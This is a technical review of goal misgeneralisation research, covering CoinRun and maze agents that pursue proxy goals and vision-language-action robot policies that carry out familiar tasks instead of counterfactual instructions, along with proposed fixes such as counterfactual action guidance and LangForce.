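Suppose the sink is in the right-hand corner of every kitchen where a robot trains. A robot that learns to put cups in the sink will behave the same as one that learns to put cups in the right-hand corner, until they are in a kitchen with the sink on the left. Several experiments deliberately train a system where the intended goal always coincides with a simpler one, then test it where the two differ. If the system competently pursues the simpler goal in the test, this is called *goal misgeneralisation*.

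### A coin that is always at the right-hand end

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on as many layouts as they like.

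Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents by reinforcement learning on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place beside the end wall. The reward was correct, giving 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. They then tested the agents, without further training, on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so it may have influenced them somewhat.

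The training method uses two connected networks, an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward from the current image. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let agents walk through the end wall. An actor with the same goal as the critic would have stopped there, but the agent kept moving right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, although both had trained on a reward for the coin.

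### Why the correct reward did not settle the goal

Let $R$ be the reward for getting the coin and $R'$ a reward of the same size for reaching the right-hand end. On the training levels the two are equal at every step, so any policy $\pi_\theta$ has the same expected return $J$ under both:

$$J_R(\pi_\theta) = J_{R'}(\pi_\theta), \qquad \nabla_\theta J_R(\pi_\theta) = \nabla_\theta J_{R'}(\pi_\theta)$$

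Training follows an estimate of this gradient, so an engineer who had rewarded the agent for reaching the end would have produced the same agent, given the same random numbers. The result depends on which goal the network learns more easily. Langosco and colleagues expect this to favour goals that depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback.

Cloning has the same problem. A demonstrator who wants the coin and one who wants to reach the wall take the same actions on these levels, so the cloning loss cannot distinguish them. Adding an instruction does not help if it is the same for every demonstration, because a constant input carries no information about which action comes next. A reward model trained on pictures of success would also be ambiguous, since every picture would show both a coin and a wall.

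The programmed reward is still correct on the test levels, but Langosco and colleagues did not let the agents learn from it there. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence that a correct reward in training does not guarantee that a policy will pursue the intended goal once it has stopped learning, but it is not evidence against optimising a correct reward again in the new environment.

They also propose a way to distinguish the wrong goal from a lack of skill. It compares two explanations of a test trajectory $\tau$: that the policy is pursuing some goal, with probability $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, or that it is following fixed reactions to whatever is in front of it, with probability $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Goal misgeneralisation requires low reward and, on average,

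$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

Langosco and colleagues generated two kinds of path on a 20-by-20 grid. Some led efficiently to the goal's old position, and others wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The researchers' method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for the efficient paths and about 7% for the wandering ones. But these paths came from a script, and the researchers say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They based their conclusions about CoinRun on watching the agents and on the experiments with the critic and the wall.

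### How much variety separates the goals

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with random coin positions in 0% to 20% of the levels. Randomising just 2% of the levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and randomising more reduced it further.

Randomly placing the coin in 2% of the 100,000 training levels affects about 2,000 levels. If an agent that always runs right hits a randomly placed coin by accident half the time, it loses only about 1% of the available reward by ignoring coins. This small loss was apparently enough to change what the agents learned over 200 million training steps.

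Randomizing the coin's position within part of the level can be enough to prevent this failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same failure when the coin was always at the end of the level, but agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% learned to collect them wherever they were.

The 2% figure from CoinRun is not a general rule, because a maze experiment needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner, and enlarged the region in steps. Performance in fully random mazes improved, but the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. An engineer also has to know which features coincide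 before deciding what to vary, and in a real kitchen there may be many more than two.

### Goals that the reward does not distinguish

In another maze, the researchers rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a random position. At test time the maze held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting trials where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Position could not explain this choice, so colour influenced the agent more than shape did.

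Choosing the yellow gem over the red line is less clearly a failure than the CoinRun result. CoinRun's reward still applies when the coin moves, but a reward for yellow lines does not determine whether a yellow gem or a red line is the better substitute. The gem is the wrong goal only if the designer meant "collect lines", and nothing in training expressed that. A cloned policy or a reward model trained on the same mazes would need extra information to choose between the two, such as an instruction whose meaning it has already learned.

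The simpler goal can also be a useful step towards the intended one. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory. Success at the training ratio of keys to chests would not have revealed this behaviour.

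### Keeping two candidate rewards

One response to ambiguous training data is to learn several rewards that fit them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested this in the game *CoinRun* with a system called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). ACE learned from training levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere and recorded the first 50 steps of each without receiving any reward. It compared these recordings with the training data to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

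A person could then look at an image that scored highly under each reward and choose the correct one. ACE practised for 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, using the chosen reward. A "prudent" version did without the person and maximised the average of the two rewards. The researchers tested every system on 50,000 levels:

| System | Coins collected |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
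| Standard reinforcement learning agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, reward chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The standard agent scored 59.1%, only slightly more than the 55.5% for a policy that ignores the coin. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, and they show it jumping against the end wall with the coin behind the agent. ACE turned back for the coin on the same level.

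The result supports keeping more than one reward when the data are ambiguous. One human answer was enough to choose between the two rewards because the system had already reduced the question to two pictures. But ACE is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how it found the rewards. It also explored and practised on the new kind of level, while the standard agent did neither. Armstrong and colleagues describe the CoinRun challenge as solved, which is too strong for an agent that misses more than a quarter of the coins. Training an agent on the true reward in the same levels would show how many of the missed coins could realistically be reached.

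### Feeding the instruction in as a reward

In *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards* (2023), Kim, Seo and colleagues tried to solve the problem while still using behaviour cloning. They compared two policies trained on the same expert demonstrations. The baseline, InstructRL, receives the written instruction, while their own policy, ARP (Adaptive Return-conditioned Policy), receives a score for how well the current image matches the instruction.

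The score comes from CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text. For an image $o_t$ and instruction $x$, the reward is the cosine similarity between their encodings, and $R_t$ is the return from that step onwards:

$$r_t = \cos\big(f_{\text{image}}(o_t),\, f_{\text{text}}(x)\big), \qquad R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} r_i$$

ARP learns to predict the expert's action from recent images and $R_t$. At test time, the researchers set the initial return to the 90th percentile of the returns in the demonstrations, and the return then changes at every step with the reward that CLIP computes. The policy therefore receives a signal that depends on the current image, whereas the encoding of an instruction stays the same throughout.

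ARP is itself a cloned policy, conditioned on return, so the experiment compares ways of giving the policy its specification, not cloning with reinforcement learning. Because no optimiser searches for behaviour that scores highly, the experiment also avoids overoptimisation, though a misleading score could still cause the policy to behave wrongly.

Kim and colleagues used CoinRun and the two mazes from Langosco and colleagues, with one instruction for each environment. In the yellow-line maze, the instruction was to collect the line, so shape was now explicitly the intended goal. They also tested ARP+, a version in which they added small layers to CLIP and fine-tuned them on the demonstrations. One part of this training makes the score change smoothly as a demonstration progresses. Another adjusts the encodings so that the expert's action can be predicted from consecutive images, which should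 reduce the influence of irrelevant backgrounds.

ARP beat InstructRL on all three tests, although the two performed similarly in training, and ARP+ did better than ARP. The scores are success rates divided by the success rate of an expert trained in the same kind of environment. In CoinRun with the coin in a random place, ARP scored 63.3% and ARP+ scored 72.4%, compared with about 90% for both on training levels. The problem remained large in the mazes, where ARP+ scored only 36.1% with the moved cheese and 41.0% with the red line.

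### New instructions and a moved cup

Kim and colleagues also gave the policies instructions not seen in training. In one test, they replaced the coin in CoinRun with a blue gem, placed it at a random position, and named the gem in the instruction. In another, called Maze III, policies trained on the yellow line had to reach a red diagonal line in a maze that also contained a yellow gem and a red straight line.

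| Test | InstructRL | ARP | ARP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun with a blue gem | 64.0% | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Maze III | 21.2% | 33.3% | 38.4% |

The blue-gem result is weak evidence that the policies understand the new instruction. The gem is the only target, so a policy does not need the word "blue" to find it, and one that only runs right will hit some gems by accident. Both versions of ARP also scored higher on the gem than on the randomly placed coin, although they had trained on coins. Better language understanding does not easily explain this gap, which may come from differences in the levels or in the expert used to scale the scores. Running the same levels with the old instruction would show how much the new words contributed.

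Maze III is a better test because the agent has to choose among three objects. An agent that always reached one of them at random would succeed a third of the time, which is also ARP's score. But ARP may often have reached no object at all, so the success rate doesn't show whether it chose better than chance when it did reach one. The result supports the claim that ARP was less likely to fail than InstructRL, but not that it followed the instruction reliably.

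Kim and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm. They trained it on 100 demonstrations of lifting a red cup from positions on one side of a line, then moved the cup to the other side. Averaged over four training runs, ARP+ succeeded in 50.9% of attempts, compared with 20.4% for a baseline called MV-MWM. But MV-MWM receives no text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of turning text into a reward. ARP without fine-tuning did about as well as the baseline, so the gain came with fine-tuning CLIP on the demonstrations. Kim and colleagues suggest that grasping needs finer control than the games do. Because there was only one cup, a failure could also come from a lack of skill in the new area rather than from the wrong goal.

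### What the comparison with goal images adds

InstructRL had little chance to learn to use its instruction, because each training set contained only one and a policy could fit every demonstration without it. A text-conditioned policy trained on hundreds of different instructions would be more likely to learn to use them. ARP's score changed during each demonstration while the instruction stayed the same, so the two policies differed in both the amount and the form of the useful information they received.

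Kim and colleagues reduce this problem by specifying the task with a goal image in both training and testing. One policy, GC-InstructRL, receives the goal image alongside the current image at every step. The other, GC-DT, uses a reward computed from the distance between CLIP's encodings of the current and goal images. Both policies are trained by behaviour cloning and have the same information about the task.

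GC-DT did better than GC-InstructRL in all three test environments. This is the best evidence in the study that the form of a specification matters, because the improvement cannot come from extra information about the goal. It might still come from CLIP, which compares the images for GC-DT, while GC-InstructRL has to learn the comparison from demonstrations. ARP, given only the sentence, did about as well as GC-DT and better than GC-InstructRL.

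To test how much CLIP's pretraining contributed, the researchers replaced CLIP with a smaller model trained from scratch on the demonstrations. In CoinRun the test score fell from 72.4% to 62.5%. In the mazes the test score fell by only three or four points, but the score on the training mazes fell from 75.5% to 18.9% with the cheese and from 64.2% to 22.5% with the line. Pretraining helped the policies learn, but it is uncertain how much it helped them choose the right goal outside CoinRun.

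### Preferences between colours and shapes

The agent chose the yellow gem over the red line in one maze, but that single result does not predict which feature agents will follow elsewhere. Brown and Young (2026) studied the question on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Some agents trained on one object only, while others trained on one object and then on another, with three million steps per stage. The researchers trained 108 agents in these two ways, and 190 more with an irrelevant object in the maze.

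They tested each agent with 276 pairs of objects. The objects included one colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on as goals. For each pair, they ran 100 mazes and counted which object the agent reached first. They converted the results into Elo ratings, the chess rating system that Cai and colleagues used to compare Minecraft agents. Ratings fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's favourite in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, although they had never had to choose between two rewarding objects in training.

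Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem, but the effect depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence. The two studies also used different networks and objects, so neither supports a general rule about whether colour or shape has more influence.

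### How early training affects later goals

Agents kept their early goals after training on new ones. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more strongly and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red highly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross did.

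Brown and Young explain this with a model similar to the Rescorla–Wagner theory of conditioning in animals. In that theory, an animal learns only as much as its existing expectations leave unexplained. If a light already predicts food, the animal learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light, an effect called *blocking*. Their model gives each object a value $v$, which is the sum of the values of its features. The probability that an agent reaches the object when it is alone in the maze is

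$$P(\text{reach}) = \frac{e^v}{1+e^v}$$

Training raises the values of the goal's features until $v$ reaches a fixed target. In a simplified version, suppose the target is 2, every feature starts at 0, and any increase is shared equally between the goal's colour and shape:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

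After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 1 because it is red. Training on the red cross adds the 1 needed to reach 2, split equally between red and the cross shape. The diamond shape keeps its value of 1 because nothing in the new mazes contradicts it. Reversing the order would leave the cross shape with 1 and the diamond shape with 0.5. If the two objects share no feature, the order makes no difference. Brown and Young found strong order effects only when the objects shared a feature.

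In the full model, some features can also gain value faster than others. This resembles *overshadowing*, where a striking cue prevents an animal from learning about a weaker one. The fitted strengths are 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. If interactions between features are ignored, the cross would account for about two thirds of a red cross's value, and red for just over half of a red diamond's. These shares match the preferences of the agents trained on those objects.

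With one set of 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, the model's predictions closed about 79% of the gap between random guessing and the best fit possible with separate ratings for every agent. A version that used only the last stage of training closed 59%, and one that used both stages without their order closed 78%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from including both stages, and very little from including their order.

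Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one kind of network and one reinforcement learning algorithm. The agents received no instruction or goal image, so the study measures the preferences that training produced, not whether a specification could override them. Engineers often train robot policies in stages too, first on a broad dataset and then on a narrower one. Earlier goals may also persist in those policies, but the policies mostly learn by cloning and take instructions, and Brown and Young did not test the model on them.

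## Counterfactual instructions given to large robot policies

Brown and Young's agents received no instruction, so they could only act on the preferences they had learned in earlier training. A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives a written instruction and learns from demonstrations of many tasks, but VLAs still often carry out a familiar task instead of the one requested. In some tests, the scene alone triggers the familiar task. In others, the policy responds to the instruction but repeats a memorised movement instead of going to where the object is.

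### How engineers train a VLA

A VLA starts from a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text from the internet. OpenVLA, an open-source example, receives one camera image and a written instruction at each step. As Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, OpenVLA's designers divided the range of each number in a motor command into 256 bins and gave each bin a rarely used token in the language model's vocabulary. The model is trained to predict the demonstrator's action with the same cross-entropy loss used to predict the next word.

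Many newer VLAs predict several actions at once, called a chunk. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives a general form of the loss for fine-tuning on demonstrations, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,d\big(\pi_\theta(o_{t-H+1:t},\, l),\; a_{t:t+h-1}\big)\right]$$

Here $o$ is the last $H$ camera images, $l$ is the instruction, $a$ is the next $h$ demonstrated actions, and $d$ measures how far the prediction is from the demonstration. The VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ uses *flow matching*, in which the network learns to turn random noise into the demonstrated actions in small steps. Whatever the form of $d$, this is goal-conditioned behaviour cloning with a sentence as the goal, and the loss does not depend on whether the policy used that sentence.

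### When the scene already determines the task

Bayes' rule separates what the image contributes to the action from what the instruction adds:

$$\pi(a \mid o, l) = P(a \mid o)\;\frac{P(l \mid a, o)}{P(l \mid o)}$$

The first factor is a vision-only prior, which is the probability of each action given the scene, regardless of the instruction. The fraction is the language term, which raises the probability of actions that fit the instruction.

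Suppose every demonstration in a kitchen moved the cup to the sink. Anyone who saw the kitchen could predict the instruction, so $P(l \mid o)$ is 1. Knowing the action adds nothing, so $P(l \mid a, o)$ is also 1, the language term is 1 for every demonstrated action, and the best policy is the vision-only prior. Now suppose half the demonstrations moved the sponge instead. The prior gives probability 0.5 to reaching for each object. With the sponge instruction, the language term is 2 for reaching towards the sponge and 0 for reaching towards the cup. A policy that ignored the instruction would now have a much higher loss.

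Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the same point as a limit on mutual information:

$$I(l; a \mid o) \le H(l \mid o)$$

The left side is how much the instruction reveals about the action once the image is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is, given the image. When each scene has only one task, both are zero, so Lian and colleagues conclude that the model cannot learn to use language for anything beyond what the image already provides.

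That conclusion is too strong, because the bound describes the training data, not the network. The loss does not reward the policy for using the instruction in such a scene, but the policy's response to a new instruction there depends on the pretrained model and on what the policy learned from other scenes. In the LIBERO-CF paper, Fang and colleagues suggest that the design of VLAs adds to the problem, because a typical input has dozens of language tokens and hundreds or thousands of image tokens, but they did not test this explanation separately.

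### Taking the instruction away

LIBERO, the simulated benchmark that Zhang and colleagues also used, has four suites of tasks called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Fang and colleagues ran three VLAs on it with and without the instruction. Lian and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision-language model on LIBERO's demonstrations without the instructions and compared it with the same design trained with them.

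| Policy | With instruction, all suites | Without instruction, all suites | Without instruction, Goal suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
| Lian and colleagues' VLA, trained with and without language | 96.5% | 71.4% | 9.8% |

The Goal suite is the exception because its ten tasks share one scene. A policy that always did the same task would succeed 10% of the time, close to three of the four results. In the other suites, the scene usually identifies the task. OpenVLA-OFT completed 98.2% of the Object tasks without being told what to pick up.

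The result for $\pi_0$ is harder to interpret because the model had always been trained with an instruction. An empty one may have disrupted it, so its low score doesn't necessarily mean that it normally relies on the words. Lian and colleagues avoid this problem because they trained their vision-only model on the demonstrations without any instructions.

They repeated the comparison on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks. The vision-only model succeeded 44.6% of the time and the ordinary one 47.8%. Assuming each model ran 50 times per task, the 95% confidence interval for the ordinary model's advantage is about −1 to +7 percentage points. The gap varied widely between tasks. On the six tasks that put an object into a cabinet, drawer or microwave, the vision-only model did slightly better, at 54.0% against 50.3%. On the four tasks that took an object from a plate, it did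 much worse, at 42.0% against 58.5%.

Lian and colleagues' last comparison used two large and varied datasets of real robot recordings, with tests in a simulator called SimplerEnv. The vision-only model's training loss was 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the ordinary model. In the simulator, the vision-only model succeeded almost 0% of the time and the ordinary model 55.2%, so the ordinary model probably did use its instructions on this more varied data. Lian and colleagues instead regard the vision-only model's failure, despite its low training loss, as their key evidence that VLAs learn to ignore language.

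### A different task in a familiar scene

High scores without language show that most of LIBERO can be passed without reading the instruction. They don't show what a policy does when the instruction conflicts with the scene. LIBERO-CF tests this by keeping LIBERO's scenes and asking for another task that is feasible there. It has 50 tasks in four suites:

- *CF-Spatial* (15 tasks) asks for objects that were only part of the background in the original task.
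- *CF-Object* (10 tasks) asks for a different object from the usual one.
- *CF-Long* (10 tasks) asks for longer sequences that involve new targets.
- *CF-OOD* (15 tasks) asks for objects that were not in the fine-tuning data.

Fang and colleagues ran each task 50 times and recorded how often the gripper touched the task's target object (the grounding rate) and how often the robot finished the task. They calculated both rates for the requested task (*faithful* behaviour) and for the scene's original training task (*biased* behaviour). The two grounding rates can add up to more than 100% because the gripper may touch both objects in one trial.

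| Policy | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Touched old object | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| $\pi_0$ | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

OpenVLA-OFT behaves almost as if the instruction had not changed. The policy $\pi_{0.5}$ completes the old task more than four times as often as the requested one. In these failures, the robot had the skill to finish a task but finished the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues later ran $\pi_{0.5}$ on three of the four suites and got success rates on the requested tasks within half a percentage point of the originals.

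The size of the problem depends on the test suite as well as the policy. On CF-Long, X-VLA completed the requested task 47.6% of the time and the old task 9.1%, but on CF-Object it never completed the requested task. The averages in the table weight each suite equally, so CF-Long accounts for most of X-VLA's success.

### Removing the object from the old task

To check whether the policies simply lacked the skill for the new tasks, Fang and colleagues repeated the CF-Spatial instructions after taking the old target object out of each scene:

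| Policy | Success with old object present | Success with old object removed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| $\pi_0$ | 34.4% | 51.1% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 24.4% | 54.4% |

$\pi_{0.5}$ therefore had enough skill to complete more than half of these tasks, and the old object had distracted it in many of the trials it failed. This is strong evidence that lack of skill alone doesn't explain the failures, but weaker evidence that the policy understands the new instruction, because removing the old object leaves fewer objects to reach for. Running the same scenes with no instruction would show how often the robot picks the right object anyway. Even with the old object removed, $\pi_{0.5}$ fails 45.6% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT 85.6%, so that object explains only part of the failures.

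### One dominant task on a real robot

Fang and colleagues also created the imbalance in a real robot's training data. For most scenes, they recorded 20 demonstrations of one task and a single demonstration of each of two alternatives, then fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on them. They ran ten trials per instruction.

In one scene, three identical white cups stood in a row, and the dominant task was to pick up the middle one. When asked for the left cup, the robot reached for the middle cup eight times and picked it up each time. When asked for the right cup, it did the same seven times. With three drink cans that differed only in appearance, it took the wrong can only once in 20 trials of the two less practised tasks. The shortcut was much stronger when the instruction identified the object by position than when it identified the object by brand.

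The same failure took other forms in longer tasks. The policy had been trained to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. It often kept this order when told to reverse it, and it frequently added the banana when told to put down only the apple.

The researchers retrained the policy with zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative task and tested four of these tasks ten times each. Successes rose from 3 to 8 to 22 out of 40. The dominant task had 20 demonstrations, so adding two of each alternative was a small change to the training data, much like randomly placing the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels. The extra demonstrations also taught the policy the movements, so the gain cannot be attributed entirely to better use of the instruction.

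### When the instruction triggers a memorised movement

A policy can also respond to the instruction and still fail to follow it. When Zhang and colleagues asked six VLAs for a different object in an unchanged LIBERO scene, three mostly took the scene shortcut and three the instruction shortcut. The gripper first closed in these places:

| Policy | Trials | At the scene's usual target | At the requested object's old place | On the requested object |
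|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| $\pi_0$ | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

Out of 1,000 trials, the gripper first closed on the requested object only twice.

This seems to conflict with LIBERO-CF, where $\pi_{0.5}$ mostly did the scene's old task. The layout of LIBERO's Object suite may explain part of the difference. Each target in that suite has one of only two fixed positions, so the remembered position of the requested object may be where the scene's old target now stands. A policy that goes to the remembered position would then reach for the old target, and LIBERO-CF would count this instruction shortcut as biased behaviour. Zhang and colleagues chose scenes in which the requested object's remembered position differs from the old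 target's current one. LIBERO-CF also includes objects that the policy never saw in fine-tuning and therefore has no remembered position for.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, describe the shortcut as a lookup:

$$\pi(a \mid s, l) = \pi\big(a \mid k(l)\big)$$

where $k(l)$ is the training instruction most similar to $l$. The policy finds the nearest familiar sentence and carries out the movement that went with it. This fits the training data for the same reason as the scene shortcut. In LIBERO's demonstrations each instruction nearly always comes with the same kind of movement, so a policy can predict the movement from the sentence without finding the object.

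One test of $\pi_{0.5}$ used 381 trials in which the instruction or the scene was changed. A person compared the robot's behaviour in each trial with the original task, the requested task and the other training tasks. The robot repeated the original task in 52% of trials and did a different training task in 15%. Including mixtures of familiar movements, 69% of trials matched familiar behaviour. The robot followed or nearly followed the changed requirement in 27% and moved incoherently in 4%. Some changes were so small that the original movement could still be correct. Excluding those trials, 87% of the remaining 291 matched familiar behaviour.

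When the researchers shifted the target by 10 cm, the gripper followed it, so the policy was not replaying its movements blindly. In nine other trials, they combined a shift with a swap of two objects. Each time, the gripper adjusted to the shift but went to the wrong object, the one now in the requested object's old place. The policy used the camera image to guide the details of the movement after it had already chosen the wrong destination.

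More demonstrations of the same kind did not solve this. Chen and colleagues trained on 25% to 100% of the original data. At every size, the success rate after swapping objects or changing the task was at least 34 percentage points lower than on the original tasks.

The lookup may also explain why VLAs respond poorly to instructions about how to carry out a task. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) tested a system in which a vision-language model watches the robot and sends it corrections or smaller steps. The corrections generally did not improve success, and frequent ones made it much worse. The paper notes that a robot's actions change throughout a recording, while the instruction stays the same and names only the task. A policy trained on such recordings may learn to use the instruction only as a label for the whole task.

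### Seeing the object but reaching elsewhere

A policy might return to an old location because it cannot find the object in the image. Zhang and colleagues tested this in $\pi_{0.5}$ by measuring attention, the mechanism through which each token in a VLA collects information from other tokens. The tokens represent the image, the instruction and the planned actions. When the researchers moved an object, the attention from the object's name to the image followed the object to its new location. Averaged over nine objects, this attention was 6.4 times as strong on the object as on the image as a whole. In $\pi_0$, the attention did not follow the object.

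Attention alone does not prove that the policy uses the information, so they cut two routes from the instruction to the actions. In the *grounding pathway*, image tokens attend to the instruction and action tokens then attend to the image tokens. In the *direct pathway*, action tokens attend to the instruction directly. They then repeated the test with swapped objects, again excluding cases where the object had landed in another task's training location.

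| Change to $\pi_{0.5}$ | Reaches to the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Grounding pathway cut | 0 |
| Direct pathway cut | 64 |

Information about the object's position was therefore already influencing the arm, but the direct pathway was counteracting it. In the original scenes, cutting the direct pathway made almost no difference, and the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials. In those scenes, remembering the object's usual place and finding the object produce the same movement, so ordinary tests cannot tell them apart. In $\pi_0$, neither cut produced a confirmed reach to the moved object, which fits with its weaker attention, so two policies can make the same mistake for different reasons.

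### Making the instruction count for more

If the vision-only prior is too strong, increasing the effect of the language term should help. Fang and colleagues do this with *counterfactual action guidance*, which needs no change to the trained VLA. At each step it computes one action chunk with the instruction and one without, then exaggerates the difference:

$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

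Setting $\omega$ to 1 gives the ordinary policy. Suppose the policy moves the gripper 4 cm left, towards the cup, when it has no instruction, and 2 cm left when it has the sponge instruction. With $\omega = 1.5$ the gripper moves 1 cm left, and with $\omega = 3$ it moves 2 cm right, towards the sponge.

The researchers obtained the action without an instruction in two ways. The simpler way gives the same VLA an empty instruction. The other trains a separate vision-only policy. Averaged over LIBERO-CF, the results for $\pi_{0.5}$ were:

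| Version of $\pi_{0.5}$ | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Guidance with an empty instruction | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| Guidance with a vision-only policy | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

Both versions change behaviour in the predicted direction, which supports the diagnosis. But guidance with the vision-only policy lowered old-task success by 24.7 points and raised success on the requested task by only 8.5 points. For OpenVLA-OFT, old-task success fell from 78.6% to 41.0%, while success on the requested task rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%. Getting the robot to stop doing the old task is evidently much easier than getting it to do the new one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance cannot give a policy a skill it lacks.

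Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that exaggerating the instruction's effect can make things worse if the instruction itself triggers the wrong movement. When they tested the empty-instruction version on scenes with swapped objects, reaches to a tin of alphabet soup fell from 21 to 5 out of 50. Most of the time the gripper closed on the butter, which was now in the soup's old place. Success on the original LIBERO tasks also fell, from 96.7% to 87.7%.

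Their own method, *pathway-separated guidance*, treats the two routes differently. It changes the velocity $v$, which is the direction in which flow matching moves the noisy action at each step:

$$\tilde v = v + 5\,v_g - v_d$$

The term $v_g$ is the change in $v$ due to image tokens attending to the object names, and $v_d$ is the change due to the direct pathway. The researchers measure each change by blocking its pathway and taking the difference in $v$. The method therefore amplifies information about where the object is and removes the direct effect of the sentence.

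With objects swapped in LIBERO's Object suite, the method raised reaches to the requested object from 22.0% to 52.6% and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. The exceptions also fit the diagnosis. The method did not help with barbecue sauce, where attention from the name was not much stronger on the right bottle than elsewhere. The measured gains may be slightly too high because the evaluation included the starting positions that the researchers had used to choose the multiplier of 5.

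On three of LIBERO-CF's suites, pathway-separated guidance raised success from 12.3% to 18.2%, while counterfactual action guidance with an empty instruction reached 17.9%. Better guidance therefore recovers some behaviour that the policy had already learned, but the policy still fails more than 80% of these counterfactual tasks.

### Changing the training instead

Lian and colleagues change the training objective. Ideally, they would like to reward the policy for choosing actions that reveal the instruction:

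$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid o, l)}{P(a \mid o)} = \log P(l \mid a, o) - \log P(l \mid o)$$

This is the logarithm of the language term in the factorisation above. It is zero if the policy acts the same with and without the instruction.

LangForce adds 64 learned tokens to the model and generates actions from those tokens alone. Training uses two branches, and each learns to predict the demonstrated action. In the first, the tokens come before the instruction and can attend only to the image, while in the second they come after it and can attend to both. An extra term rewards the model if the tokens from the first branch make the instruction easier to predict than the image alone does. At test time, only the second branch controls the robot.

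LangForce raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% in SimplerEnv and from 47.8% to 52.6% in RoboCasa. With the new tokens but without the two-branch training, success in SimplerEnv reached only 57.5%, so most of that gain came from the training. It is less clear why the training helps, because the tokens in the vision-only branch cannot contain anything about the instruction that isn't already in the image, so the extra term does not directly measure the quantity in the formula.

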